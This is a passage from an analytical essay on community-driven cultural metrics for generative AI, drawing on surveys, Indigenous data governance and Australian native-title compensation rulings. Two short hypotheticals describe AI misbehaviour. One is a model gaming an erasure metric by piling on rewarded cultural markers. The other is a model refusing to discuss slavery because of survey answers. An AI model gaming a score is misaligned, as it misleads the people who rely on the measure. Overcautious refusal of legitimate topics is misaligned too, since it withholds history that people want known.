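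The last objection is that findings from Lahore or Colombo may not apply anywhere else. The researchers aim for *transferability*, meaning that people elsewhere judge how well the findings fit their own setting. Most of the seven categories for Indian stories resemble one of the five dimensions for pictures, which is some evidence that parts of the findings transfer. But Bhagat and colleagues knew the earlier work, so the two lists are not fully independent.

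Johnson and colleagues found that blind people in Britain, like people in Kerala and Tamil Nadu, cared whether an object could be told apart from similar ones, which is close to specificity. But all three groups also asked whether the object would work, which none of the five dimensions quite covers. Participants imagined holding a cane, and pointed out that a mridangam, a South Indian drum, can't be tuned without its leather straps. The five dimensions are therefore a useful starting point in a new community, as long as people there can add to them.

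## Who speaks for a community and who controls the measure

Participants in the South Asian workshops could say what was wrong with a picture and why, but Google's researchers designed the sessions, named the five dimensions and decided what to do with the results. The term "community-driven" could describe this arrangement as well as ones that give people far less control or far more.

### Degrees of control

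Members of a community may take part in four kinds of decision:

- *How to rate an output.* The people who rated pictures for *CulturalFrames* did this, but the researchers had decided what to ask them.
- *Which categories to use.* The blind participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops did this when they helped decide what a picture of a braille notetaker should show.
- *What to measure in the first place.* Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, worked with people who had used its services to define "thriving" before anyone measured it.
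- *Who may use the data.* Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, makes outsiders sign an agreement before they can use some of its language tools.

Ratings from community members alone don't make a metric community-driven, because someone else has chosen what they rate. Researchers can also share one decision with a community and keep control of another. For example, native speakers proposed many of the questions in *BLEnD* but had no say over who used the dataset after its release.

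*The thick and thin of public involvement* (Tennison, 2025) distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects people's quick reactions, from "thick" involvement, which asks them to think hard about a complicated matter. The distinction is useful, but it concerns participants' effort more than their power. A four-hour workshop counts as thick even if the company running it can ignore everything the participants say.

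### The argument for coproduction

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) argue that some measures need more than consultation. They focus on wellbeing, which they call a *thick concept* (distinct from Geertz's thick description) because it both describes and evaluates. They borrow a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, under which a concept is thick if facts guide where people apply it, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine which cases it covers.

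Cultural erasure passes this test. It is a fact that the invented summary of Timkat leaves out the baptism of Jesus. Calling this omission erasure implies that the developers should fix it. The omission belongs with other cases of erasure only because people care about the festival's religious meaning.

Researchers can handle a thick concept in three ways. They can turn it into a technical term and set its moral content aside, for example by defining "erased" as a ratio above three. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it, as Basu and colleagues did when they chose an ideal for *GeoDiv*. Or they can settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people the research will affect.

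Alexandrova and Fabian favour using a political process to define terms when research is close to policy, because a definition then gives whoever writes it power over other people's lives, and scientists are not the only experts on what makes a life go well. They accept a technical term in highly theoretical work, and the researchers' own judgement where the result would hold under any definition. By this reasoning, a researcher could work alone when exploring how a model stores mythology, but a company would need to involve others in defining a cultural score that it uses to decide whether to release a model.

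They call their version of the process *coproduction*. Members of the public, service providers and scholars share power over the measure and contribute different knowledge. People who live with a problem know most about what the concept should include, and notice when a questionnaire is confusing. Scholars know how to build a scale, and service providers know whether it is practical to use on a busy day.

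For Turn2us, 1,550 users of the charity's services first answered a survey about thriving. A working group of people with experience of financial hardship, charity staff and academics then held 23 interviews with one another and agreed on a theory. Another 12 people with experience of hardship examined the theory at a workshop before it went out in a second survey. The project paid these partners at the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

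The group produced a definition and some possible questions, but no validated scale. The case therefore shows that people can define a thick concept together, but not whether they can turn the definition into a reliable score. The 12 newcomers mostly changed the wording, perhaps because the theory was good or because they arrived too late to change much else.

Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that participation can become a box-ticking exercise or a form of public relations, and that their method may not suit national statistics. They also describe how experts can regain control at the end of the process. In health research, patients may say that a certain ability is crucial to their lives, but statisticians may then drop the question because the answers don't meet their statistical criteria. The makers of a cultural metric could similarly override a community if they removed every item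 on which raters disagreed.

### What earthquakes suggest about shared measures

Sharing control over a measure may also weaken it as a measurement. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, supports this claim with the history of seismology. Early scales graded an earthquake's intensity at each place by signs that residents cared about and could report, including "general panic". These reports helped scientists map dangerous areas, but the steps on the scales were unequal and the signs sometimes conflicted.

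In 1935, Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single magnitude calculated from instrument readings. A later scale came closer to measuring the energy released and gave consistent results across regions and instruments. To achieve this, seismologists had to exclude residents' concerns and redefine the size of an earthquake. The new numbers were of little use for mapping local danger, so seismologists later returned to residents' reports to map it.

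Ohnesorge concludes that researchers will often have to choose between a true quantity and a measure that fits the values of the people it affects. One historical case can't show how often, but the comparison suits cultural metrics. Developers can use a checklist from Kerala to fix a picture of a racing boat, but they can't use it to tell whether Kerala fares worse than Wales. A single scale for both would have to leave out much of what people in each place care about.

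For most purposes, the local measure seems better. People worry about erasure because of the damage it may do in a particular place, so it is more like intensity than magnitude. It is also doubtful that anyone could show that the step from 2 to 3 on a scale of cultural representation equals the step from 3 to 4.

### Evidence and authority

Both sides in this debate assume that we can identify the people whose values count. Ohnesorge distinguishes a narrow choice, which favours the people a measure directly concerns, from a wide choice, which favours the general public. For a minority culture, the wide choice could let the majority decide. For example, if the Norwegian public voted on how AI should depict the Sámi, Sámi voters would be a tiny minority.

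A narrow choice of who speaks for a community raises the question of who belongs to it. At a seminar in January 2025, Alice Oh, who worked on *BLEnD*, pointed out that a Korean annotator might draw on Korean heritage, life in the United States and a career in computer science (Biega, Born and colleagues, *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI*, 2025). The annotator's answers would be evidence about Korean life, but nobody in Korea chose her to speak for them or could replace her, and paying her doesn't change that. A benchmark can use such answers as testimony, provided its makers don't present them as Korea's position.

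Letting only local residents speak for a community can exclude most of its members. Te Hiku Media, whose full name is Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, the broadcaster's own account, reports that 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region. People who have stayed may, however, know more about the local dialect.

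Official representatives have weaknesses too. Ambassadors might choose the whitewashed pictures that one Pakistani participant expected them to want, and religious leaders might approve a description of their faith that women or smaller sects within it would reject. A researcher could therefore record which body approved a measure and consult people whom that body tends to overlook.

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) calls Indigenous nations rightsholders because international declarations and some states recognise them as political bodies. Charities, businesses and informal groups of Indigenous people are stakeholders, with an interest in the outcome but no inherent sovereignty. A company can therefore negotiate with an Indigenous nation, but most of the groups in cultural benchmarks, such as Punjabis or speakers of Nigerian English,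 have no comparable political body.

Even when researchers find the right people, the work they ask of them may be unpleasant. Participants at the 2025 seminar warned against making the people most likely to suffer a harm responsible for identifying it. A Dalit rater, for instance, may have to look at hundreds of demeaning pictures to show that a model produces them. Nobody else can fully judge what those pictures imply, so researchers can only reduce the burden. Outsiders can first remove known faults, such as text in the wrong language. Researchers can also reuse earlier testimony instead of collecting it again for every new model.

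### Google's survey of 13 countries

Surveys ask less of each person and reach far more people. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, a Google team (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 adults online in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. Most countries had between 300 and 533 respondents, but Cameroon had only 56.

The team first asked people to explain "culture" in their own words, so that later questions wouldn't influence their answers. These typically combined language, traditions, beliefs and the arts. Respondents then picked the three social identities, out of 19, that mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first (48%), followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%).

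Most respondents left nationality out of their top three, though benchmarks often sort people by it. Answers also differed widely between countries. In Indonesia, 74% chose ethnicity or tribe and 11% chose education, compared with 12% and 60% in Italy.

Van Liemt and colleagues describe weighting the countries by population, but the overall figure of 48% matches the unweighted count, in which the United Arab Emirates counts for slightly more than India. Weighting by population would raise it to about 54%. In the published age table, Nigeria's respondents are split exactly in half between two age bands, with nobody over 34, and every American figure is a multiple of one twenty-ninth. This suggests that the table covers only a handful of people in some countries, so it is hard to tell whether older people took part.

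Inaccurate information was the harm that worried respondents most, whether or not they knew much about generative AI. The team also asked whether any aspects of their culture should "NEVER be represented in generative AI tools":

| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
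| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Cameroon | 43% | 34% | 23% |

Neither "yes" nor "no" won a majority in any of the 13 countries. Cameroon had only 56 respondents, so its figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points and its top ranking is unreliable. But a substantial minority in every country wanted some things kept out, and developers ignore these people when they assume that more coverage is always welcome.

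The examples people gave were requests for very different things. A Nigerian named prayers, and a Cameroonian named language and ancestral libations. An Indian answered "Stereotypical representations of my country", which is more a request for better pictures than for no pictures. Some Americans named slavery. If a model refused to discuss slavery because of their answers, it would erase a history that many descendants of enslaved people want others to know.

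The team recommends that models never generate the most sacred material, such as certain prayers, and depict other religious subjects only when they can do so accurately. It also proposes "cultural configuration files" that would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's location.

One answer from the United Arab Emirates shows the difficulty with using location to identify a respondent's community. The respondent wanted AI to leave out the pyramids and Egyptian monuments. Most people in the Emirates are foreign nationals, and this one was presumably Egyptian. A setting for the Emirates based on that answer would restrict pictures of Egypt for users in Dubai and leave users in Cairo unaffected.

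Van Liemt and colleagues recognise that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes. Their choice of languages adds to the problem, since they surveyed India in English, which only about one Indian in ten speaks. A survey can show how common a wish is, but it can't determine who has the right to decide. If a ceremony belongs to one clan, the number of other citizens who want to see it doesn't matter.

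### When a higher score is a greater wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about a people's ceremonies, and ten of them concern knowledge that only initiated members may hold. A model that answers the other 90 correctly and declines those ten scores 90%, while a model that answers all 100 correctly scores 100%. The benchmark ranks the second model higher, but the community would prefer the first.

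The benchmark's makers would also have done wrong before testing any model, since they need the restricted answers to mark the test. They could instead reward a model for declining to answer and directing the user to the people responsible for the knowledge. This requires only a list of restricted topics, though even a list may reveal too much. If a model does answer, an outsider can't tell whether it has revealed a real secret or invented one. Custodians could check a few answers privately, if they were willing.

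Communities restrict knowledge for different reasons. A 2019 Smithsonian Institution policy, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, lists several. Material may belong to particular individuals or clans, require a certain level of knowledge to understand, threaten a community's wellbeing if outsiders see it, or cause offence when someone misuses or sells it. A ban on commercial use might be enough to prevent offence over sales, but a clan's private song should not be in an AI model at all.

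Under Liu and colleagues' definition, leaving out such a song isn't erasure, because no better output would include it. But the same reasoning could protect a government that declared a minority's history too sensitive to discuss. A refusal deserves the most weight when it comes from the people the knowledge belongs to, and much less when it comes from someone with a reason to hide what happened to others.

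Secrecy can also hurt the community itself. Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika warns that when communities withhold knowledge to prevent exploitation, they may also keep it from their own members and so stop it from passing to the next generation.

### The CARE principles and Māori speech

Indigenous scholars and their allies drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. Many scientists already followed the FAIR principles, which ask that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* page explains that this emphasis on sharing overlooks differences in power and the history behind them. CARE adds four requirements:

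- *Collective benefit*: Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them.
- *Authority to control*: they should decide the rules for the data, including data that others hold.
- *Responsibility*: people who work with the data should build respectful relationships and help communities develop their own data skills.
- *Ethics*: Indigenous peoples should assess the benefits, harms and future uses by their own values.

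These principles cover cultural benchmarks because Carroll and colleagues count stories, languages and ancestral knowledge as Indigenous data. But they are deliberately general and don't settle what to do when two clans disagree about a story.

Te Hiku Media has put similar ideas into practice. To build a program that could transcribe its archive of Māori radio, it first asked elders to read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up and provided over 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. An IEEE Spectrum article, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), reports that the resulting system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%.

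Te Hiku's licence rests on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku describes itself as the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner, and any benefit must go to the people the recordings came from. It doesn't release Māori data openly because it expects larger organisations would profit most. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026) makes the same point about standard open licences, which give the same terms to a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company, though the company can do much more with the data.

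Outsiders must sign a legally binding agreement to use Te Hiku's programming interface, as Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. They may not use it for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building collections of Māori text or speech. The last rule would probably stop an outsider from using it to make a benchmark without permission. Te Hiku can therefore refuse to let outsiders use the interface for measurement as well as for products. But other researchers can't freely check Te Hiku's accuracy figures or compare them with those of a rival system.

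Te Hiku also accepts limits on its use of other people's recordings. According to a release from RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, Te Hiku may not make money from the archive recordings, reuse them beyond what the parties agreed, or receive any that carry restrictions.

A contract binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Some communities attach Traditional Knowledge labels to items in museums and libraries, as the Passamaquoddy tribe did with its 1890 recordings in the Library of Congress. The labels explain how the community wants others to treat an item, but they aren't legally enforceable.

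Control also costs money. Te Taka Keegan at the University of Waikato developed a synthetic Māori voice from recordings of one respected speaker, using what the university's *A voice for the future* describes as an unrestricted gift from Google. Keegan hasn't released the model and is discussing its guardianship with the speaker's three tribes. A Wellington company donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which whoever holds the voice will need another way to pay for these.

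### Should anyone encode culture at all?

The January 2025 seminar discussed this question at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The 28 participants included computer scientists, anthropologists, musicologists and people from the film industry. Emanuel Moss, a researcher at Intel, argued that no individual contains a culture and no simple rules describe one. He asked whether benchmarking culture might do harm, and what could go wrong when companies store culture in their databases.

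A working group then discussed which parts of culture developers can encode, which they should, and who should decide. Some members wanted more data to capture a fuller range of expression. Others thought more data would help little without the context and expertise to interpret it. They gave the example of Indigenous languages that use more verbs relative to nouns, whose distinctions may disappear in translation. The group also worried that collecting more data would mean more surveillance of the people who provide it.

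They agreed more readily on changes that don't need new data, such as better evaluation, different interfaces, and models that indicate whose perspective they reflect and where their knowledge has gaps. They also wanted "cultural protocols", or rules about what to leave out. In their summary, Biega and colleagues rarely attribute positions to individual members of the group, and they record no final answer to whether anyone should encode culture.

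Whether a community should contribute material about its culture probably depends on the material. Models have already learned about most cultures from the web, so if a community withholds everything, they are left with whatever outsiders wrote. That is a good reason to contribute material about a public festival such as Nowruz, but contributing material about a restricted ceremony would only add to the harm.

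Models that flag their own gaps might help in both cases, but developers would first have to learn what is missing. People could tell them about the festival, but the ceremony's custodians might be willing to say only that it exists, and some would not want to say even that.

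## What happens to culture when it is scored

A measure of culture can be accurate and still do damage, because people act on scores. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder discuss this effect, which they call *reactivity*, in an interview with José Ossandón, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021). In their best-known case, a magazine ranked American law schools partly by how many of their graduates had jobs, and some schools responded by hiring their own unemployed graduates for short periods. The employment figures could be correct and still be a worse guide than before to whether a law degree led to a career.

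### Putting different things on one scale

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines *commensuration* as the comparison of different things by a common metric. Prices compare things this way, and so does any cultural benchmark that reports an average. If questions about a snack and a funeral rite are each worth one point, a developer can make up for a wrong answer about the rite with a correct answer about the snack.

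Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power. They also consider what is at stake when people call something incommensurable, meaning that no common scale fits it. Sometimes the refusal to compare is part of what people value. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone who would give up a friend for the right price has misunderstood what a friend is. A people may feel the same way about a sacred place.

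*Culture Counts* puts dollar values on what First Nations people care about. Respondents chose the best and worst features of various situations and said whether they would accept each situation overall. Estimates based on these answers valued access to traditional country at up to $440,000 per person per year. The method at least lets people rank their own priorities, so officials don't have to guess them. But a reader could take the figure as the price at which someone would give up access, when some respondents may only have meant that access mattered more than any other feature.

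### A$1.3 million for cultural loss

The High Court of Australia faced the same difficulty in *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), usually known as *Griffiths*. The Ngaliwurru and Nungali Peoples held native title around the town of Timber Creek, meaning land rights under their own traditional laws that Australian law recognises. Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory government granted land and built public works on about 127 hectares, which extinguished or impaired those rights. The court awarded A$320,250 for economic loss, based on half the land's freehold value, plus interest. It separately upheld A$1.3 million for *cultural loss*, meaning damage to the claimants' connection to the land and to their right to draw spiritual sustenance from it.

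The trial judge had reached the second figure by identifying the government's acts, then the claimants' connection to the land under their own laws, and then the effect of the acts on that connection. Much of the evidence was testimony, and the judge heard some of it on the land. Witnesses described the Dreamings, spiritual beings whose journeys shaped the country and who remain present in it. The government had built water tanks on the path of the Dingo Dreaming. One man said the tanks hurt him and made him feel *puru maring*, which two anthropologists compared to the English "gut wrenching". Others felt ashamed because neighbouring groups blamed them for not looking after their part of the Dreaming.

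The judge also took account of facts that pointed to a smaller sum. Cattle stations and earlier building had already weakened the connection, the claimants still had rights over other land, and some of them had accepted certain developments.

The judge declined to value each affected lot and add up the results, because under the claimants' laws the Dreamings run through the whole landscape. He could have done so, since the anthropologists had mapped the lots, the sacred sites and the Dreaming tracks. The High Court agreed with him. It compared the government's acts to holes punched in a single large painting, where one has to look at the entire work to judge the damage. The award also did not depend on the number of claimants, since the loss belonged to the group and would continue for generations.

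The trial judge regarded the assessment of A$1.3 million as essentially intuitive, and no formula produces that figure from this evidence. The High Court called the award a "social judgment" about what the Australian community would consider appropriate, and asked only whether the sum was plainly excessive. Presumably a somewhat higher or lower figure would also have survived the appeal.

The court therefore didn't claim to have measured the claimants' grief, although it was evidence of the loss. It also didn't claim that A$1.3 million would repair anything, or that the claimants would have accepted it in advance. One claimant, who died before the ruling, had talked about making a builder pay for damage to another Dingo site, but said "that wouldn't fix the Dreaming up."

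### How the award became a rate per hectare

Within a few years, lawyers were using the award as a price per hectare. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Davey on behalf of the Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra Peoples* (2026), the claimants sought compensation for a mine and port at McArthur River. They divided the A$1.3 million award by the 127 hectares it covered, multiplied the result by their own 13,070 hectares, and got A$133.79 million. They then argued that the damage was also more severe, and asked for at least A$225 million.

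The judge wrote that there was "no algorithm, no tariff and little precedent". She accepted the rate per hectare as a rough check but warned against relying on it. A small area may contain more sacred sites than a large one, and people may feel less connected to land that others have already developed. According to the National Native Title Tribunal, she assessed the cultural loss at A$60 million, then took off 10% for benefits the claimants would receive under an agreement with the mining company.

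The same thing happened in May 2026 in the Federal Court of Australia's *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026), a claim over iron ore mines run by Fortescue. The Yindjibarndi people sought A$1 billion for cultural loss. The state proposed A$5–10 million, and Fortescue no more than A$8 million. Scaling up from *Griffiths* would have given about A$576 million, but the judge rejected that as excessive and awarded A$150 million. The Yindjibarndi corporation and Fortescue have since challenged the ruling, according to the court's online file, and the state has lodged its own appeal.

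The next table shows each award divided by the area of land involved. The Yindjibarndi case appears twice, once for the 563 square kilometres covered by the mining tenements and once for the 135 of those that the mining project occupies.

| Case | Award for cultural loss | Area | Award per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek (*Griffiths*) | A$1.3 million | 127 ha | A$10,200 |
| McArthur River | A$54 million | 13,070 ha claimed | A$4,100 |
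| Yindjibarndi, all tenements | A$150 million | 56,300 ha | A$2,700 |
| Yindjibarndi, mining project only | A$150 million | 13,548 ha | A$11,100 |

The Yindjibarndi award is either the lowest or the highest, depending on which area one divides it by. Neither ranking shows whose loss was greater, and no judge offered the figures as a way to compare losses. But once an award is a number, anyone can divide it by another number and report the result without the judgment's warnings.

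### When the indicator becomes the definition

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied this kind of drift in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), a book about global indicators of human rights, trafficking and violence against women. People who design an indicator have to simplify a disputed idea and often depend on existing data. Later users see a name and a number and may come to understand the idea through the indicator.

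This could easily happen with cultural metrics. If other companies adopted the museum-centred definition of culture that the raters of PaLM's city descriptions used, a model that mentioned more museums in Lagos would be scored as containing more Lagos culture. Developers, journalists and eventually officials in Lagos might all start to use the word "culture" that way, and it would become harder to argue for including the trading customs that the definition left out.

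An indicator can also become a target. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Simply selecting high scores causes a mild form of the problem. Suppose a developer generates many pictures and keeps only those that score two standard deviations above average on an automatic metric. If the scores and people's ratings both follow bell curves, then, in standard deviations above average:

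*expected rating = correlation × score*

The best metric in *Culture in Action* had a correlation of about 0.45 with people's ratings of cultural faithfulness. People would therefore rate the selected pictures only about 0.9 standard deviations higher, less than half the improvement measured by the metric. Selecting by a weak metric can still be worthwhile.

Training a model to improve the score is riskier, because it can weaken the correlation. For example, a model trained to lower its Identity Erasure Rate could learn to add markers, which the formula rewards, until all its emails were caricatures.

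A model's score can also rise unintentionally if the test questions end up in its training data. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose jobs include testing language-model systems for representational harms. Half of them were uncomfortable using public benchmarks or datasets under any circumstances, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Cases of developers deliberately tuning a model to a cultural score are harder to find, perhaps because few such scores have affected sales so far.

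### Maps and territories

In *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, a magazine article in Communications of the ACM, Rida Qadri, Michael Madaio and Mary Gray (2025) compare a cultural dataset to a map, which is useful only to people who understand how it simplifies the world. Their example is the Mercator projection, which helped sailors navigate but distorts the relative sizes of the continents.

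One criticism of datasets is that they strip social facts of the context that gives them meaning. Moderation software trained on lists of offensive terms has flagged "queer" as hate speech even when gay people were using it about themselves. Platforms have censored the Arabic word *shaheed*, or martyr, although people also use it for someone who died of an illness. A larger dataset would not necessarily help. If many of the additional photographs of a country came from tourists or colonial museum collections, the dataset would still show the country from much the same point of view.

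Maps and cultural tests are alike in that both make trade-offs to suit a purpose. Mercator's map distorts area to keep compass directions correct, and a test of holiday foods gives up depth so that software can mark the answers. These trade-offs are faults only when someone uses the map or the test for a purpose it doesn't suit.

The comparison with the Mercator projection works less well for error. Mercator enlarges areas by a factor of 1/cos² of the latitude, so a reader can correct for the distortion, but no such rule exists for a dataset of weddings. Qadri, Madaio and Gray also connect the projection with the borders that colonial powers drew between communities. Yet in Nigeria, about 10 degrees from the equator, Mercator exaggerates areas by only 3%. The trouble there arose because officials gave little weight to who lived where and had the power to draw the border anyway. Better data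 would have helped only if those officials had been willing to use it.

The comparison with a map also suggests that there is one territory, which a good enough survey could get right. Critics of positivism reject a similar assumption, as does the article, which refers to "multiple and tenuous ground truths". Mapping a mountain does not change it, but people may change how they dress, speak or describe themselves in response to a category, so a dataset may be more dangerous than a map in that respect.

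#### Categories that stop moving

Qadri, Madaio and Gray describe a cultural dataset as a snapshot that starts to go out of date as soon as someone collects it. Good measurement practice can make this worse, because researchers have to reuse the same questions and answer key to find out whether models have improved since 2024. The longer a series runs, the more useful it becomes for comparison and the more reluctant its owners will be to change it. If Koreans stop eating a certain school lunch but the answer key still lists it, a model that gives the current answer will be marked wrong.

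The article suggests storing several interpretations with each object. A record of an Akan drum could describe it both as a reminder of the slave trade and as an instrument that people play today. A chatbot that drew on such records might answer a question about saris by asking which kind the user meant. Someone would still have to add new interpretations as they appear, without removing old ones just because they had become unpopular.

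#### The appetite for more data

A low score is a reason to collect more data, and a higher score on one topic draws attention to the remaining topics. Qadri, Madaio and Gray recall a Lewis Carroll story in which a character boasts of a map with a scale of a mile to the mile, which would cover the entire country if unrolled.

The Timber Creek case shows how this demand for measurement can harm the people concerned, even when they want the measurement. To prove their loss, the claimants revealed knowledge about a ritual ground that was restricted by gender. The trial judge heard this evidence on site, but the High Court remarked years later that the transcript didn't make clear everything the witnesses had conveyed, some of it possibly by gesture.

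A court can hear culturally sensitive material in closed session and redact it from the judgment, as the Federal Court did in the Yindjibarndi case. The makers of a public benchmark cannot offer comparable protection, so a community's only safeguard may be to refuse to contribute.

### What practitioners need from a measure

In 2024, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners in North America and Europe, mostly at technology companies. The practitioners knew of many published tests for representational harm but rarely used them. All 12 had rejected tests that didn't suit their systems. For example, a test of stereotypes about race may be irrelevant to a tool for summarising meetings. Many practitioners wrote their own tests from private data instead.

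They also doubted whether the tests measured what their names suggested. One examined a dataset for finding gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples contained words such as "woman" but had nothing to do with gender bias. Others found the results hard to interpret. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

Some practitioners gave a harm lower priority, or didn't measure it, if they could see no way to fix it. This is understandable, but it favours faults like gibberish shop signs over faults like a missing religion, where people can disagree about the remedy. Several also had little incentive to measure representational harms, compared with failures that make a product work badly for customers.

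Reliability, which academics often emphasise, hardly affected their choices. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most tests had failed on validity or relevance before anyone considered reliability.

The sample probably leans towards people who had trouble with published tests. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and interviewed only one of them. Some participants couldn't answer every question because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

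Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish a definition of what they measure, explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8, and build tests from parts that others can replace. This seems to conflict with Qadri, Madaio and Gray's warning about reusing one culture's datasets in another, but the two are compatible if teams reuse only the procedure. A team in Nairobi could reuse the software and interview method from a South Indian checklist, but would need to write new questions and check again that the results were meaningful.

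#### Passing the test

One participant's company wanted a list of "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", which a system would have to pass before release, as in ordinary software engineering. Such a list is good at catching faults that return after developers have fixed them, but people may also treat a pass as evidence about cases it leaves out. A company might truthfully announce that its image generator had passed a cultural test, and a ministry might then buy it for schools, though no community had approved that use.

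Something similar happened at the McArthur River mine. Before parts of the project went ahead, a government authority consulted some of the Aboriginal custodians about protecting sacred sites, and set conditions such as fences. The claimants argued that these consultations did not amount to agreement to the works, and the Federal Court of Australia accepted this. The judge gave some weight to the real protection the sites received, but the consultations were much narrower than a decision about whether the mine should exist. The custodians could discuss where a fence should go, but had no power to stop the project.

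### What numbers make possible

If people refuse to put a number on culture, others may value it at zero. In the Yindjibarndi case, the court ordered Fortescue to pay A$136,757 for economic loss, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation lodges Full Court appeal* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of the award for cultural loss. If the judge had left out spiritual harm as unmeasurable, the company would have owed almost nothing.

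Simple counts helped too. Fortescue's own documents listed 240 heritage places from which it had removed artefacts, and according to the data, mining had completely destroyed 124 of them. The count doesn't fully capture what the places meant, but it is hard to dismiss as an exaggeration, and it shows people who have never been there how much was destroyed.

Numbers can be useful in the same way inside an AI company. A manager who hears one complaint about a picture of Peshawar may treat it as an isolated mistake. If testers find the same fault in 700 of 1,000 pictures, and in 720 after an update, the manager has evidence of a persistent problem and a way to tell whether the next repair works. A team with those figures also has a better case for staff and money than one with only a collection of faulty pictures.

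A lack of numbers can also perpetuate neglect. One of the practitioners spoke a European language with little online text and considered building a test for it, but decided that too few people would use the test. Without one, nobody could show managers how badly their systems served the language's speakers, so there would be little demand for a test.

These benefits come from fairly modest numbers: a count, a change over time, or a sum that a court is willing to call a judgement. None requires an overall score for how well a model handles a culture.

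### Comparing the safeguards

Publishing a *profile*, with a separate result for each aspect, limits the trade-offs that come with commensuration. Suppose one model scores 80 for factual accuracy and 40 for showing variety within a culture, while another scores 60 for both. Both average 60, but the first might work better for a quiz app and the second for a picture book. But buyers like rankings and can average the results themselves. Setting a minimum for each aspect helps, because a model that falls below the minimum for variety can't compensate with a high score for accuracy.

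Giving benchmark questions an *expiry date* deals with stale answers and, if the new questions stay private, with contamination. It also makes scores harder to compare over time. Statisticians have the same problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, so they measure the old and new baskets together for a period. Benchmark makers could run both versions on the same models for a year. Questions about slang would need to expire sooner than questions about the date of a festival, and a community should be able to withdraw a question early.

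*Published disagreement* lets readers see that a category is still in dispute, which makes it harder for an indicator to become the category's definition. But a developer who wants to do nothing can use the disagreement as an excuse. Publishing it may also expose the people who disagreed. In a panel of five, neighbours might easily guess who objected to the official picture of a festival, so researchers would sometimes have to withhold details or combine panels.

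None of these measures prevents a company from using a good result as permission to release a product. To prevent this, a developer would have to decide in advance that a low score can stop a release but only other evidence, including the views of the people depicted, can justify one. This rule would also weaken the effect of Goodhart's law, because developers would gain little from raising a model's score above the minimum.

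## When a fault in a system becomes harm to a culture

A low score can be a good reason to hold back a model, but it measures only the model's output. The third task that Prabhakaran and colleagues set in 2022 was to trace faults in output to harm in a *cultural system*, meaning the people, practices and institutions that make, pass on, judge and earn a living from a culture. The system around sabar drumming in Dakar, Senegal, would include the drummers, the relatives who teach them, the drum makers, the families who hire players for weddings, the elders who complain when a rhythm is wrong, and the hotels that pay for shows.

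### Who or what suffers the harm

Damage to this system could fall on any of these:

- *Individuals*: a drummer loses bookings, or a child becomes ashamed of the family trade.
- *The group*: drumming families lose standing, or lose their say over how others present their music.
- *The practice*: rhythms drop out of use, even if every former drummer has found a better job.

An AI system's output may harm some members of a culture and benefit others. Suppose a group's custom allows only men to play the drums, and an image generator keeps showing women playing them. Elders might object on behalf of the group, while a girl who wants to learn might be delighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) warns that leaders sometimes exaggerate how much their group agrees, so a researcher who asked only the elders would record a harm and miss the girl's approval.

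Philosophers disagree about whether the end of a practice matters apart from its effects on people. Charles Taylor regards some goods as irreducibly collective, and thinks that French in Quebec deserves to survive for its own sake as well as for its usefulness to current speakers. Will Kymlicka values cultures for what they do for their members. He calls them "contexts of choice" because they supply the options from which people form and revise their plans, and he thinks that belonging to a respected culture supports self-respect. On Kymlicka's view, the end of a rhythm is a harm only if it leaves somebody with poorer options or less standing. This kind of harm is easier to investigate than the loss of something valuable for its own sake, because researchers can ask people about their options.

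### Change, loss and harm

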